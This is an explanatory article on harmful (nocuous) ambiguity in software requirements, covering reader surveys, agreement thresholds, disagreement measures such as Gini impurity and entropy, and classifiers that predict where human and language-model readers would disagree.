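# Measuring Harmful Ambiguity by Disagreement Among Human and Language-Model Readers

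## What makes an ambiguity harmful?

Language is ambiguous when it can have more than one meaning. This is a practical problem in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering in which people work out what a system is for and write it down. Customers, developers and testers all rely on the same document, usually written in ordinary prose. If a developer reads a sentence differently from the customer, the developer may build something the customer didn't order. Many sentences are ambiguous on some analysis, but most of them cause no trouble. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify the ambiguities that do lead to misunderstanding, and one way is to check whether readers disagree about what a text means. These readers used to be only people but can now also be language models, which raises the question of whether the texts that models disagree about are the same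 ones that people disagree about.

*Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) includes examples of a harmful and a harmless ambiguity. The harmful one is "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode". Of 13 people with software engineering backgrounds, seven thought that "it" meant the schema and six the system behaviour. The harmless one is "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse". The grammar allows "it" to mean either the prototype or the process, but everyone chose the prototype.

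An ambiguity is *nocuous* when competent readers resolve it differently, which risks misunderstanding. It is *innocuous* when the wording is ambiguous but readers resolve it the same way. A *reading* is the interpretation a reader settles on. Few real cases are as clear-cut as the prototype sentence, so an analyst also needs a threshold for how much agreement makes an ambiguity innocuous.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the harm with a requirement to convert a 24-bit image to an 8-bit image and then "display it". A customer who wants to see the 24-bit image and a developer who plans to show the 8-bit one can both sign the document in good faith. They need a warning that readers interpret the sentence differently. A tool that worked out the most likely meaning of "it" would still leave them with incompatible readings.

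An ambiguity is "harmful" here if it is likely to mislead readers. Researchers in this area don't measure the damage it eventually causes, but use disagreement among readers as a proxy for it. Chantree (2007), whose doctoral thesis *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* develops the nocuous/innocuous distinction at length, concedes that people rarely trace an expensive mistake back to a particular passage.

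### Why the readers matter as much as the text

The engineering body IEEE, in its recommended practice for requirements specifications, calls a specification unambiguous only if every requirement has exactly one interpretation. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, reply that no specification could meet this standard, since somebody will always understand it differently. They think a test by Davis, another writer on requirements, is closer to what engineers need. Ten people are asked to interpret a sentence, and if they give more than one interpretation, it is probably ambiguous. The test can still miss an interpretation that an eleventh person might find.

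On this view, whether a sentence is nocuous depends on who reads it. Yang and colleagues call ambiguity a "conjoint property" of a text and a group of readers' interpretations of it. A requirement may be innocuous for customers, analysts and programmers who share knowledge of the domain, but nocuous for a translator of the user manual who lacks that knowledge. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) gives the example "Generate a dial tone", which is clear within one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system, where national standards conflict.

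A requirement for a water tank shows an awkward consequence of the definition. The pumps must shut off if the water level stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. Because the level varies continuously, "the level" over those four seconds could mean the mean, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The software engineers on the project assumed the minimum and noticed no alternative, although the root mean square would be the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering. Under their interpretation, if the tank has large, fast waves, the water can get dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Berry and colleagues admit that they made the same assumption and saw no ambiguity either, because the text didn't mention waves.

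A panel of software engineers would presumably have agreed on what that sentence meant, so it would have been innocuous by definition, yet the system would still have been unsafe. Agreement shows only that these readers share a reading. The writer may have meant something else, and the next group of readers may interpret the sentence differently.

### Kinds of ambiguity, and what is merely vague

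Both of the opening sentences contain *anaphoric ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which earlier phrase a pronoun refers to. *Coordination ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of the phrases joined by "and" or "or" a modifier applies to. In "architectural components and connectors", the connectors may or may not be architectural. *Attachment ambiguity* is uncertainty about which part of the sentence a phrase belongs to. "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours", an example from Kamsties and colleagues, could mean that the product shows a forecast for the next 24 hours or that it shows the current weather for 24 hours. *Scope ambiguity* is uncertainty about how much of the sentence words such as "all", "a" and "not" apply to. "All sections have a hallway" could mean that all the sections share one hallway or that each has its own.

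Any of these can be harmless. *Trick or Neat* (2025), a paper on how language models handle ambiguous sentences, makes this point about attachment. A sentence of the form "somebody does something to something with something" always has two grammatical structures, but knowledge of the world can rule one out. In Berry and colleagues' example "No one has seen a pig with wings", no sensible reader takes the wings to be the instrument of seeing. Their other example, "The police shot the rioters with guns", remains ambiguous because either side could have had the guns.

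These four kinds are easy to define and to build surveys around, but they are not necessarily the main source of trouble. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document contained four purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that, like the water tank example, depended on knowledge of the project or its domain. Sentences that look almost like logic can also divide readers. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 104 practitioners on 12 conditional clauses of the "if A and B then C" sort and concluded that there is no single way to interpret such clauses formally.

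Ambiguity differs from both vagueness and generality. Chantree counts a passage as ambiguous if it has two or more discrete interpretations, whereas a vague expression has a continuum of them. "Tall" is vague because a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further facts about him would settle it. "Cousin" is general because it covers men and women, and a speaker can use it without deciding between them, whereas a speaker who uses the ambiguous word "bank" has to mean either the river's edge or the financial institution.

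The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness matters for measurement, because a researcher can count how many people chose the schema and how many chose the behaviour, but has no obvious categories for counting opinions about "fast". Some terms are hard to classify. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) treats "real-time" as ambiguous because people from different backgrounds settle on very different meanings; a software engineer, for example, may take it to require millisecond precision. But the term could just as easily be called vague, and whether readers disagree about it depends on how finely the researcher sorts their answers.

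### Ambiguity that nobody notices

Readers who interpret a sentence differently may not realize that it has more than one reading. An *acknowledged ambiguity* is one that readers report as ambiguous. In an *unacknowledged ambiguity*, readers interpret the text differently, and each notices only one reading. The linguist Poesio had earlier made a related distinction in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, using "perceived ambiguity" for when a listener arrives at more than one interpretation of an utterance.

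Chantree regards unacknowledged ambiguity as more dangerous than the acknowledged kind because readers who don't notice a second reading don't ask the author which one was meant. The sentence is never rewritten, and the misunderstanding carries over into later stages of the project. In *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues call this "subconscious disambiguation" and describe its effects at each stage. An analyst who misreads a sentence this way specifies the wrong system. An implementer builds the wrong thing from a sound specification, and a tester may write the wrong tests, pass wrong answers or reject right ones. The writer is often unaware of the other reading too.

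The most serious example in this literature is the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the worst disaster in aviation history. Before the collision, a Dutch pilot told the control tower "We are now at takeoff". One party took this to mean that the aircraft was in position on the runway, and the other that it was taking off. Chantree thinks it likely that neither realised the sentence could mean anything else, though this is a reconstruction after the event.

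It is harder to say how common such cases are in requirements. In *TAPHSIR*, Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022) had two trained annotators examine 737 pronouns from 22 industrial specifications and mark each possible antecedent as correct, incorrect or inconclusive. They treated a pronoun as an acknowledged ambiguity if either annotator chose "inconclusive", and as an unacknowledged ambiguity if the labels conflicted. They counted 342 of the pronouns (about 46%) as ambiguous, and about 87% of those as unacknowledged. It is believable that most of the ambiguity was unacknowledged, but the exact share is less trustworthy because, with only two annotators, one careless label is enough to turn a clear pronoun into an unacknowledged ambiguity.

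Being confident in one reading is also close to, but not the same as, being unaware of the others. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, respondents saw every candidate antecedent highlighted, which readers of a real specification would not, and could answer that they were not sure. All 13 readers of the MANUAL sentence still committed to a reading. Because they had the alternatives in front of them, their answers show that they were confident in one reading, but not that they were unaware of the others.

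Acknowledged ambiguity can also be harmful. Chantree points out that an ambiguity counts as acknowledged only for a fixed group of readers. A later reader may see just one meaning. A reader who notices the ambiguity may also assume that the author left the choice open on purpose, and pick whichever meaning is convenient.

### Giving a reading, detection and enumeration

A researcher can ask a reader to do several things with an ambiguous text. *Giving a reading* means committing to one interpretation, as the 13 people did with the MANUAL sentence. *Detection* means saying whether the text is ambiguous. *Enumeration* means listing the readings the text allows. A reader can be good at one of these and bad at another.

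In experiments with German university students, summarised by Kamsties and colleagues, the students mostly understood the text but failed to notice most of its ambiguities. Students who turned a prose document into a more formal requirements model interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, but building the model revealed only 9% of them. Even teams of three reviewers who were looking for ambiguities, with a checklist and 4.5 hours of combined work, found only 18%, or 25% when the technique was specific to the domain. Putting "is the requirement ambiguous?" on a checklist therefore does little good, because readers usually don't notice the ambiguity.

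Kamsties and colleagues judge it most effective to ask several stakeholders separately what a requirement means and then compare the answers. This uses only the first task, since the comparison exposes the ambiguity and no participant has to notice it. The procedure is expensive, so they thought it practical only for small sets of requirements. That expense is a good part of why language models are appealing as readers.

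Enumeration can also flag harmless ambiguities. A careful reader of the prototype sentence could correctly list both grammatically possible antecedents and then report a problem, even though all the human readers understood the sentence the same way. Detection can fail in the same way, because a sentence can be ambiguous without readers disagreeing about what it means.

Some datasets combine detecting ambiguity with comparing readings. For example, *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023), which reconstructs the tool by Yang and colleagues, counts a pronoun as ambiguous if either of two annotators marked it as ambiguous or if the two interpreted it differently. By this rule, 103 of 200 requirements were ambiguous, but the total does not show how many of those ambiguities either annotator had noticed.

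Language models show similar gaps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but did not reliably show that awareness in their ordinary answers. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), models asked to find ambiguous programming requirements flagged so many clear ones that only about half of their warnings were right, and they had trouble locating the ambiguity. Enumeration has its own benchmarks, beginning with the one in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023). A score on one task is weak evidence about the others, and none of these scores directly measures whether a set of models, each asked only for its reading, would disagree where people disagree.

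### Putting a number on a split

Comparing splits across many texts requires a measure of how divided the readers are. Two measures are common, and both are zero when all readers agree and highest when they divide evenly.

*Gini impurity* for two options is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of readers choosing one of them. It equals the chance that two readers, drawn at random with replacement, chose different options. For the MANUAL sentence it is 2 × 7/13 × 6/13, or about 0.497, just short of the maximum of 0.5.

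*Entropy* is the sum of each reading's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed: −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is measured in bits, and an even split between two readings gives exactly one bit. The MANUAL sentence has an entropy of about 0.996 bits.

Readers in the same survey nearly agreed on the sentence "Supervisors may only modify tasks they supervise to the agents they supervise". Twelve took "they" to mean the supervisors, and one took it to mean the tasks.

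| Split among 13 readers | Gini impurity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 6 | 0.497 | 0.996 |
| 12 to 1 | 0.142 | 0.391 |
| 13 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy and Gini impurity rank the sentences in the same order, but entropy is more sensitive to rare readings. When one reader in 13 disagrees with the rest, entropy reaches 39% of its two-option maximum, while Gini impurity reaches 28%. This sensitivity is useful if the dissenter noticed a real second reading, but not if they chose the wrong option by mistake.

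With more than two options, Gini impurity becomes 1 − Σ pᵢ², the form that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applies to the labels of 13 language models. The maximum scores for Gini impurity and entropy rise with the number of options. Three equally popular readings give a Gini impurity of about 0.667 and an entropy of about 1.585 bits, so raw scores for texts with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

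Both formulas count different answers as disagreement even when the answers mean the same thing. One sentence in the survey by Yang and colleagues describes a subsystem that checks "the CCSDS parameters" and "stores these parameters if they are valid". Asked what "they" referred to, seven readers picked the first phrase and seven picked "these parameters". This split gives an entropy of one bit and a Gini impurity of 0.5. But both phrases refer to the same parameters, and once the researchers merged the two answers, all 14 readers agreed and both measures fell to zero.

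## How is reader disagreement turned into a test?

The simplest test is a poll. Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, who wrote the textbook *Exploring Requirements*, treat ambiguity as diversity of interpretation. In *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a chapter Weinberg later posted online, they give several informed people the same requirement, ask each to independently estimate something such as cost, and divide the largest estimate by the smallest.

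They tried this on two extreme cases. When they told people to draw a pencil line of a stated length, width and position, everyone drew nearly the same line. When they asked roughly a thousand people to "design a transportation device" and estimate its manufacturing cost, the answers ran from $10 to $1.5 billion, a ratio of 150 million to one. (The chapter gives 1.5 billion to one, which is an arithmetic slip.)

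Gause and Weinberg also used the poll on a real project. A manufacturer of electrical components was considering an automated system for handling catalog requests, and its president couldn't decide whether to authorise it. They asked 14 qualified people to estimate the cost independently. The estimates ranged from $15,000 to $3 million, and when the president saw the ratio of 200 to 1, he halted the feasibility study until there was a clearer requirement.

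The poll takes little effort, and in this case it changed a decision. But the ratio depends on only two of the 14 answers, so a single wild guess can inflate it, and adding more people can never lower it. People may agree about what to build but disagree about its cost, or name the same price for different systems. The ratio also doesn't show which sentence causes the disagreement. Researchers who wanted to test individual sentences therefore asked people which reading they had chosen.

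### Seventeen readers and three possible answers

Francis Chantree and three colleagues published a test of this sort for coordination ambiguity in 2006, and Chantree describes it in full in the thesis. They took 639 sentences containing "and", "or" or "and/or" from a collection of requirements documents, and extracted 138 examples in which a modifier could apply either to both joined phrases or only to the nearer one. They rewrote any phrase that allowed more than two structures as simpler versions with two each. They also shortened long sentences, hid product names and left out the surrounding text.

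Seventeen people in academia, all with specialist knowledge of computing, judged each example. They could answer that the modifier applied to both phrases, that it applied only to the nearer one, or that the example was "ambiguous so that it might lead to misunderstanding".

Chantree chose 17 readers so that a near-consensus was unlikely to result from guesswork, even if two of them answered carelessly. If 11 people guess between two readings, the chance that two or fewer pick a given one is (1 + 11 + 55)/2¹¹, or about 3.3%. With ten people it is about 5.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. (Since the consensus could form around either reading, the chance for 11 people is actually double, about 6.5%.) A pilot study had suggested that about a third of all answers would be "ambiguous", so Chantree multiplied 11 by one and a half and rounded up to 17.

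The results were consistent with the pilot on this point. Of the 2,346 answers, 40.5% applied the modifier to both phrases, 24.9% applied it only to the nearer one, and 33.7% were "ambiguous". The rest were missing or spoiled. Any rule for turning these answers into a verdict therefore has to specify how to count an "ambiguous" answer.

The 2006 rule, which Chantree calls the weighted method, handles the two kinds of ambiguity separately. Let *b* be the number of readers who apply the modifier to both phrases, *n* the number who apply it only to the nearer one, and *a* the number who answer "ambiguous". The sentence is an acknowledged ambiguity if "ambiguous" is at least as common as each of the two readings (*a* ≥ *b* and *a* ≥ *n*).

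To test for unacknowledged ambiguity, the rule ignores the "ambiguous" answers and calculates the minority's share of the rest:

*u* = min(*b*, *n*) / (*b* + *n*)

If nobody chose either reading, *u* is zero. The sentence is an unacknowledged ambiguity if its *u* is higher than the average for all the sentences, which was 15.3%. It is nocuous if it meets either condition.

For example, four readers of "Project manager and designer" thought that "project" applied to both jobs, eight thought that it applied only to the manager, and five answered "ambiguous". Five is less than eight, so this isn't an acknowledged ambiguity. But *u* is 4/12, or 33%, well above the average, so the phrase is nocuous. By this rule about 46% of the 138 examples were nocuous.

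When the average is the cut-off, the verdict on a sentence depends on which other sentences are in the survey. If the researchers added a batch of badly written requirements, the average would rise and some sentences would change from nocuous to innocuous, even though nobody had read them differently. Unless every sentence has the same *u*, some will be above average however well the document is written. Chantree says that the cut-offs are partly intuitive and that colleagues in requirements engineering had approved them as suitable.

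### A threshold for agreement

In *Detecting Dangerous Coordination Ambiguities Using Word Distribution*, Chantree, Willis and colleagues used the same 138 examples but set an adjustable minimum level of agreement. Willis, Chantree and de Roeck developed the idea in 2008. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010) restate it in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*. They define the *certainty* of a reading as the percentage of readers who choose it, and call a text nocuous if no reading has a certainty above the chosen *ambiguity threshold*, τ.

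"Ambiguous" answers count towards the total but not towards any reading. Of the 17 readers of "Security and Privacy Requirements", 12 thought "security" and "privacy" both described the requirements, one disagreed and four answered "ambiguous". The certainty of the leading reading is 12/17, or about 0.71, so the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 0.7 and nocuous at 0.8.

In 2011, Yang and colleagues applied the threshold to pronouns. They took 200 examples from 11 requirements documents and divided them into five online surveys of 40. The 38 respondents were academics, research students and software developers. Each could complete several surveys, but none twice. Every pronoun received at least 13 judgments.

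A pronoun can have more than two possible antecedents, so the definition has to work for any number of readings. A pronoun is innocuous at threshold τ if one candidate has a certainty greater than τ, and nocuous otherwise. Yang and colleagues require τ to be above 0.5, so that no more than one candidate can pass. They also allow τ to be as high as 1.0, which taken literally would make every pronoun nocuous, because no certainty can be greater than 100%. But they report that 20% of the pronouns were innocuous at 1.0, so they must have counted unanimous agreement as passing.

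More pronouns count as nocuous as the threshold τ rises. The share was 10% at τ = 0.5, a third at 0.7, 48% at 0.8, 62.5% at 0.9 and 80% at 1.0. At 1.0, a pronoun is nocuous unless readers are unanimous, so they were unanimous about only one pronoun in five.

The nocuous share rises unevenly as τ increases, partly because the panels were small. It jumps from 48% to 61% between 0.8 and 0.85, but rises by only 1.5 percentage points between 0.85 and 0.9. With 13 readers, two dissenters leave a certainty of 84.6%, which passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.85. One dissenter leaves 92.3%, which passes at both 0.85 and 0.9. Changing τ therefore affects a panel of 13 only if it changes how many dissenters are allowed.

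Users choose τ according to how much disagreement they are willing to tolerate, so no calculation gives the right value. Chantree recommends a high threshold for safety-critical systems and a lower one for informal specifications that people will discuss before acting on them. Yang and colleagues suggest a value between 0.7 and 0.9 for practical use, so that one reader's careless mistake isn't enough to classify a sentence as harmfully ambiguous.

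They also get the order backwards when they suggest that an analyst could deal with the worst ambiguities first by starting with a high threshold and lowering it. By their own definition, a high threshold makes nearly everything nocuous, including pronouns with a single dissenter. The analyst should instead start near 0.5 and raise the threshold later.

Half of the coordination examples were nocuous at a threshold of about 0.58, but for pronouns the threshold had to reach about 0.83. Yang and colleagues (2010) take this difference to suggest that pronouns are less likely than coordinations to cause misunderstanding in technical documents, but some of the gap may come from the surveys' answer options. The coordination survey offered "ambiguous" as a full answer alongside the two readings, whereas people who didn't choose a reading in the pronoun survey could say only that they weren't sure.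 A third of the answers in the coordination survey were "ambiguous", and each of them lowered the certainty of the leading reading.

### What is an "ambiguous" answer worth?

The 2006 rule and the threshold can lead to opposite results from the same answers. Suppose that nine of 17 readers choose one reading, none choose the other, and eight answer "ambiguous". Under the 2006 rule the sentence is innocuous, because it has neither an acknowledged ambiguity (eight is less than nine) nor an unacknowledged one (*u* is 0/9). With a threshold of 0.8 the sentence is nocuous, because the certainty of the leading reading is only 9/17, or 53%.

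The table gives the verdicts on this invented count, three real examples from the survey, and another invented count. It lists the answers in this order: both phrases, nearer phrase only, "ambiguous".

| Example | Answers | *u* | 2006 rule | Certainty | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Privacy Requirements | 12, 1, 4 | 7.7% | innocuous | 71% | nocuous |
| Project manager and designer | 4, 8, 5 | 33% | nocuous | 47% | nocuous |
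| Definition of electrical characteristics and interfaces | 4, 4, 9 | 50% | nocuous | 24% | nocuous |
| Invented | 9, 0, 8 | 0% | innocuous | 53% | nocuous |
| Invented | 14, 3, 0 | 17.6% | nocuous | 82% | innocuous |

The last row shows that the threshold isn't always stricter than the 2006 rule. Three of the 17 readers understood the sentence differently from the others, and none of the 17 noticed a problem. The 2006 rule gives extra weight to this kind of hidden conflict, but a threshold of 0.8 allows it.

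The rules treat "ambiguous" answers differently. Under the 2006 rule, they don't count unless they are at least as numerous as the answers for each reading. This makes sense if the people who gave them would ask the author what the sentence meant, or would divide in the same way as everyone else when forced to choose. Under the threshold, an "ambiguous" answer counts against the leading reading as much as a vote for another reading does. With two readings, this is equivalent to assuming that every undecided reader would choose the less popular one. If the eight undecided readers in the invented example had to choose, the result could be anywhere between 17–0 and 9–8, and the threshold treats it as 9–8.

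Under the 2006 rule, a single reader can also change the result. If one of the nine readers switches to "ambiguous", the count becomes eight, none and nine, and the sentence becomes an acknowledged ambiguity and therefore nocuous. Under the threshold, the same switch lowers the certainty from 53% to 47%. Both are below 0.8, so the result stays the same.

The choice of rule matters a good deal for the coordination data, because most of the dissenting readers had noticed the ambiguity. Chantree found that, on average, about 19% of the readers who didn't choose the leading reading chose the other one, while 81% answered "ambiguous". The minority reading got more votes than "ambiguous" in only four of the 138 examples. So when one of these sentences fails the threshold, it is usually because many readers said it might mislead people, rather than because they understood it in conflicting ways.

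Chantree also tried a third rule, which leaves out the "ambiguous" answers and applies a threshold to the rest. This is the most direct measure of conflicting readings, but it would count the nine-to-none example as unanimous, even though almost half the panel thought the sentence could mislead someone.

### When two answers mean the same thing

The threshold gives a reliable result only if the answers are sorted correctly. If the two equivalent answers about the CCSDS parameters were counted separately, each would have a certainty of 50%, and the sentence would be nocuous at any permitted threshold.

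To merge such answers automatically, Yang and colleagues trained a program to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It compares each pair of phrases on 12 features, such as whether they share a main word, whether one is an abbreviation of the other and whether both are singular or both plural. When it judged that two phrases matched, it was right 82% of the time, and it found 74% of the real matches. If the program misses a match, readers who agree appear to disagree, and the writer gets a false alarm. A wrong match is worse because it can hide a real disagreement.

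### Predicting what the readers would say

It is impractical to survey 13 or 17 people about every pronoun and every "and" in a long specification, so the researchers used the survey responses to train classifiers, programs that learn to predict the panel's judgment from features of the text.

For coordination, most of the useful cues came from word statistics in the British National Corpus, which contains more than 100 million words. If writers often join two words with "and", as they do with "security" and "privacy", readers are likely to treat the pair as a unit and apply the modifier to both. If a modifier often occurs with the nearer word and rarely with the further one, readers are likely to apply it only to the nearer word. Both cues can mislead. For example, "project" often modifies "manager" in the corpus and never modifies "designer", so the second cue predicts that readers will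 agree about "Project manager and designer", but eight readers chose one reading, four chose the other, and five answered "ambiguous".

Chantree first combined seven such cues in a program to pick out the examples that were innocuous under the 2006 rule. On examples held back from training, 62% of those the program called innocuous were innocuous, compared with 54% if it had called every example innocuous. It found 56% of the innocuous examples. The results varied widely across parts of the data, as expected with only 138 examples.

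With the adjustable threshold, the same seven cues did best at about τ = 0.57, where the examples divide evenly into nocuous and innocuous and guessing is hardest. Their accuracy there was 14 percentage points higher than giving every example the same verdict would achieve. In 2010, Yang and colleagues reported a gain of around 21% at nearly the same threshold, using a classifier with revised cues and a different learning algorithm. But this classifier outperformed a uniform verdict only at thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.75. At the high thresholds suited to a safety-critical project, calling every coordination nocuous worked just as well.

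The pronoun classifier has more steps because it assesses each possible antecedent. Yang and colleagues used 17 cues. One favours a candidate that has the same grammatical role as the pronoun. Another is based on meaning, so if "they" live somewhere, "they" are more likely to be individuals than services. The classifier predicts whether each candidate will get more than the threshold share of votes, a smaller share or none, and labels it positive, questionable or negative accordingly. A second step combines the labels. Broadly, a pronoun is innocuous if one candidate is positive, or if only one is questionable and the rest are negative.

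With all 17 cues, the classifier labelled 76.3% of the candidates correctly at τ = 0.8. Removing the cue about grammatical roles lowered accuracy the most, but only to 72.3%, so no single cue was decisive.

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the complete system. The cautious version treats a weakly positive or weakly negative label as a possible sign of nocuous ambiguity, while the plain version takes the labels at face value. *Precision* is the share of warnings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of nocuous pronouns that the system finds. The second column of the table gives the share of pronouns that are nocuous, which is also the precision of a system that flags every pronoun.

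| τ | Nocuous share | Cautious: precision | Cautious: recall | Plain: precision | Plain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 95% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 31% | 98% | 34% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 44% | 98% | 45% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 56% | 98% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 67% | 98% | 69% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 82% | 99% | 82% | 95% |

The cautious version achieves its high recall by flagging most of the pronouns. At τ = 0.8, 96 of the 200 pronouns are nocuous. The reported percentages imply that the cautious version finds about 94 of these but flags roughly 167 pronouns in total, so the writer still has to check more than four in five. The plain version flags about 141, but about 14 of the 59 or so that it clears are nocuous.

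The cautious version saves the writer the most work at the lowest threshold, although precision falls with τ and Yang and colleagues say that performance does too. At τ = 0.5 it flags roughly 79 pronouns, including 19 of the 20 that are nocuous, and the writer can skip the other 121. Three-quarters of the warnings are false, but the writer has far fewer pronouns to check to find the most divisive ones. At τ = 1.0 it is hardly better than flagging everything.

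### Why warn the writer?

Yang and colleagues favoured recall, following the advice of Berry and colleagues that a tool should find every ambiguity of the type it looks for, even if it also raises some false alarms. A writer can dismiss a false alarm after rereading the sentence, but may never look again at a nocuous pronoun that the tool misses.

The tool lets the author choose between readings, because most readers may be wrong about what the author meant. Authors know what they meant and usually know who will read the document. Yang and colleagues compare the tool to a spell-checker, which highlights problems as the author writes but leaves the author to correct them. The author may sometimes keep an ambiguity to leave room for later negotiation.

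Another approach is to set the meaning by rule. In Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English for writing specifications, a pronoun always refers to the most recent and most specific noun phrase available, so every pronoun has exactly one official meaning. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a stakeholder who doesn't know the rule may read the text as ordinary English and interpret it differently.

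*Automatic Detection of Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, Willis and de Roeck, 2010) presents a prototype that extracts sentences with coordination ambiguity from a document and then classifies them as nocuous or innocuous. In 2011, Yang and colleagues still described their tools as prototypes and didn't know whether they would be useful on real projects.

More recent tools use language models, and some also suggest new wording. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* tested four small models, the best of which had a recall of 0.75 in detecting requirements that people with different backgrounds might misinterpret. Human evaluators then scored the models' rewritten requirements for relevance, clarity and consistency. Those scores don't measure whether different readers would now agree on what the requirements mean. Testing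 that would take another survey like Chantree and Yang's.

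## How far can a panel of readers be trusted?

Yang and colleagues trained their classifier on the verdicts of small panels and scored it by how often it matched those verdicts. When a panel's verdict is wrong, a classifier that matches it is wrong too. Some of the panels' error comes from chance, and researchers can calculate how much. The rest depends on who the readers are, what the researchers show them, and whether the difference between two readings matters to anyone.

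### The error in a panel of 13

At a threshold of 0.8, the leading reading needs more than 80% of the votes. Since 80% of 13 is 10.4, at least 11 readers must agree. Suppose that the 13 are a random sample from a large population of possible readers, and that a share *p* of this population understands the sentence in one particular way. The chance that at least 11 of the 13 do so is

*P* = 78*p*¹¹(1 − *p*)² + 13*p*¹²(1 − *p*) + *p*¹³

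The three terms cover two dissenters, one dissenter and no dissenters. There are 78 ways to pick two dissenters from 13 people and 13 ways to pick one.

If 90% of the population agree, the terms are 0.245, 0.367 and 0.254, which add up to 0.866, so about 13% of panels would wrongly call the sentence nocuous. If only 70% agree, the terms are 0.139, 0.054 and 0.010, so about 20% of panels would wrongly pass it as innocuous.

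The table gives the chance that a sentence passes as innocuous at τ = 0.8, for panels of different sizes.

| Share of the population who agree | 13 readers (11 must agree) | 17 readers (14 must agree) | 50 readers (41 must agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Increasing the panel from 13 readers to 17, the number Chantree used, reduces the false alarms but not the false passes, because the larger panel allows three dissenters instead of two. Fifty readers would make both errors rare for these examples. A sentence right at the threshold has a roughly even chance of passing or failing, however many people answer.

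Many real sentences are close to the threshold. In Yang and colleagues' data, 39% of the pronouns were nocuous at τ = 0.75 and 61% at τ = 0.85, so the certainty of the leading reading was between those values for about 22% of them. In that range, the verdict at τ = 0.8 would usually reverse if one reader changed their mind.

Thirteen readers are enough to identify a badly divided sentence, such as the MANUAL sentence, which split them seven to six. If 80% of the population agreed about that sentence, a panel of 13 would contain six or more dissenters only about 3% of the time. However, a unanimous panel can still miss a minority reading. If a fifth of the population understands a sentence differently, 13 readers will all agree about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³), so a panel may miss some such sentences in a specification that contains hundreds.

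These figures are also optimistic because they assume random sampling. The pronoun surveys reached only people who worked or studied in computing, and this kind of calculation cannot show how customers would have answered.

### Careless answers and artificial conditions

Careless answers, which Chantree calls "rogue judgements", count the same as real differences of opinion, and they cause more false alarms at stricter thresholds. Suppose everyone understands a sentence the same way, but each reader has a 5% chance of picking a wrong option by mistake. At τ = 0.8, a panel of 13 will wrongly class the sentence as nocuous if three or more readers make a mistake, which happens about 2.5% of the time. At τ = 0.9, two mistakes are enough, and the false alarm rate rises to 13.5%. If the test requires unanimity, one mistake is enough, and the rate is 49%.

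A random-answer rate of about 5% is plausible. In their survey of practitioners, Fischbach and colleagues included an option that they thought nobody who read the sentence carefully would choose, and it received 2.1% of the answers. Someone clicking at random among the three options would choose it a third of the time, so random clicks may have made up about 6% of all answers.

The sentences in the surveys were also marked, unlike ordinary text. Yang and colleagues highlighted the pronoun and every phrase it might refer to, and Chantree put brackets around the phrases in question. Marking could increase disagreement by suggesting readings people would never have considered, or reduce it, because people who see the options may think harder and settle on the sensible one. Without a second group that saw the same sentences unmarked, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

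One alternative is to have people write down what they think a requirement means. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, a case study of a failed software project, de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) had three experienced professionals do this separately and then meet to compare their answers. To show that two interpretations differed, the reviewers had to give an argument or an example. This method doesn't suggest readings to the reviewers, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

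Missing context is probably a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues showed readers each pronoun with at most the preceding sentence for context. One passage described a 24-bit identifier called the L1ID, then said that "in conjunction to the BCID, it uniquely defines an event". Seven of the 13 readers weren't sure what "it" was. In the original document the paragraph had the heading "L1ID", which might well have resolved the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues accept that some of the pronouns they classed as nocuous would have been innocuous to informed readers of the whole document. Chantree also removed the context, so the same doubt applies to the coordination data.

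### Who is a competent reader?

The definition of nocuous ambiguity refers to competent readers, but the researchers mostly recruited people who were easy to reach. Chantree's judges ranged from postgraduates to professors, all fluent in English but not all native speakers. Chantree thought their skills were similar to those of many people who read requirements. Of the 38 respondents in the pronoun surveys, 25 were native speakers and 22 had at least three years' experience in software or requirements engineering.

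A panel made up only of experts in the system's domain would treat some sentences as harmless because experts find them clear, even though other stakeholders might misread them. Experts make the fewest mistakes, but they would still miss this kind of ambiguity. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about training their classifier on specialist text, which could teach it to overlook such sentences. De Bruijn and Dekkers saw something close to this in their own panel, whose members agreed about some requirements that a separate review had marked as vague, apparently because they shared an IT background and understood the technical terms in the same way.

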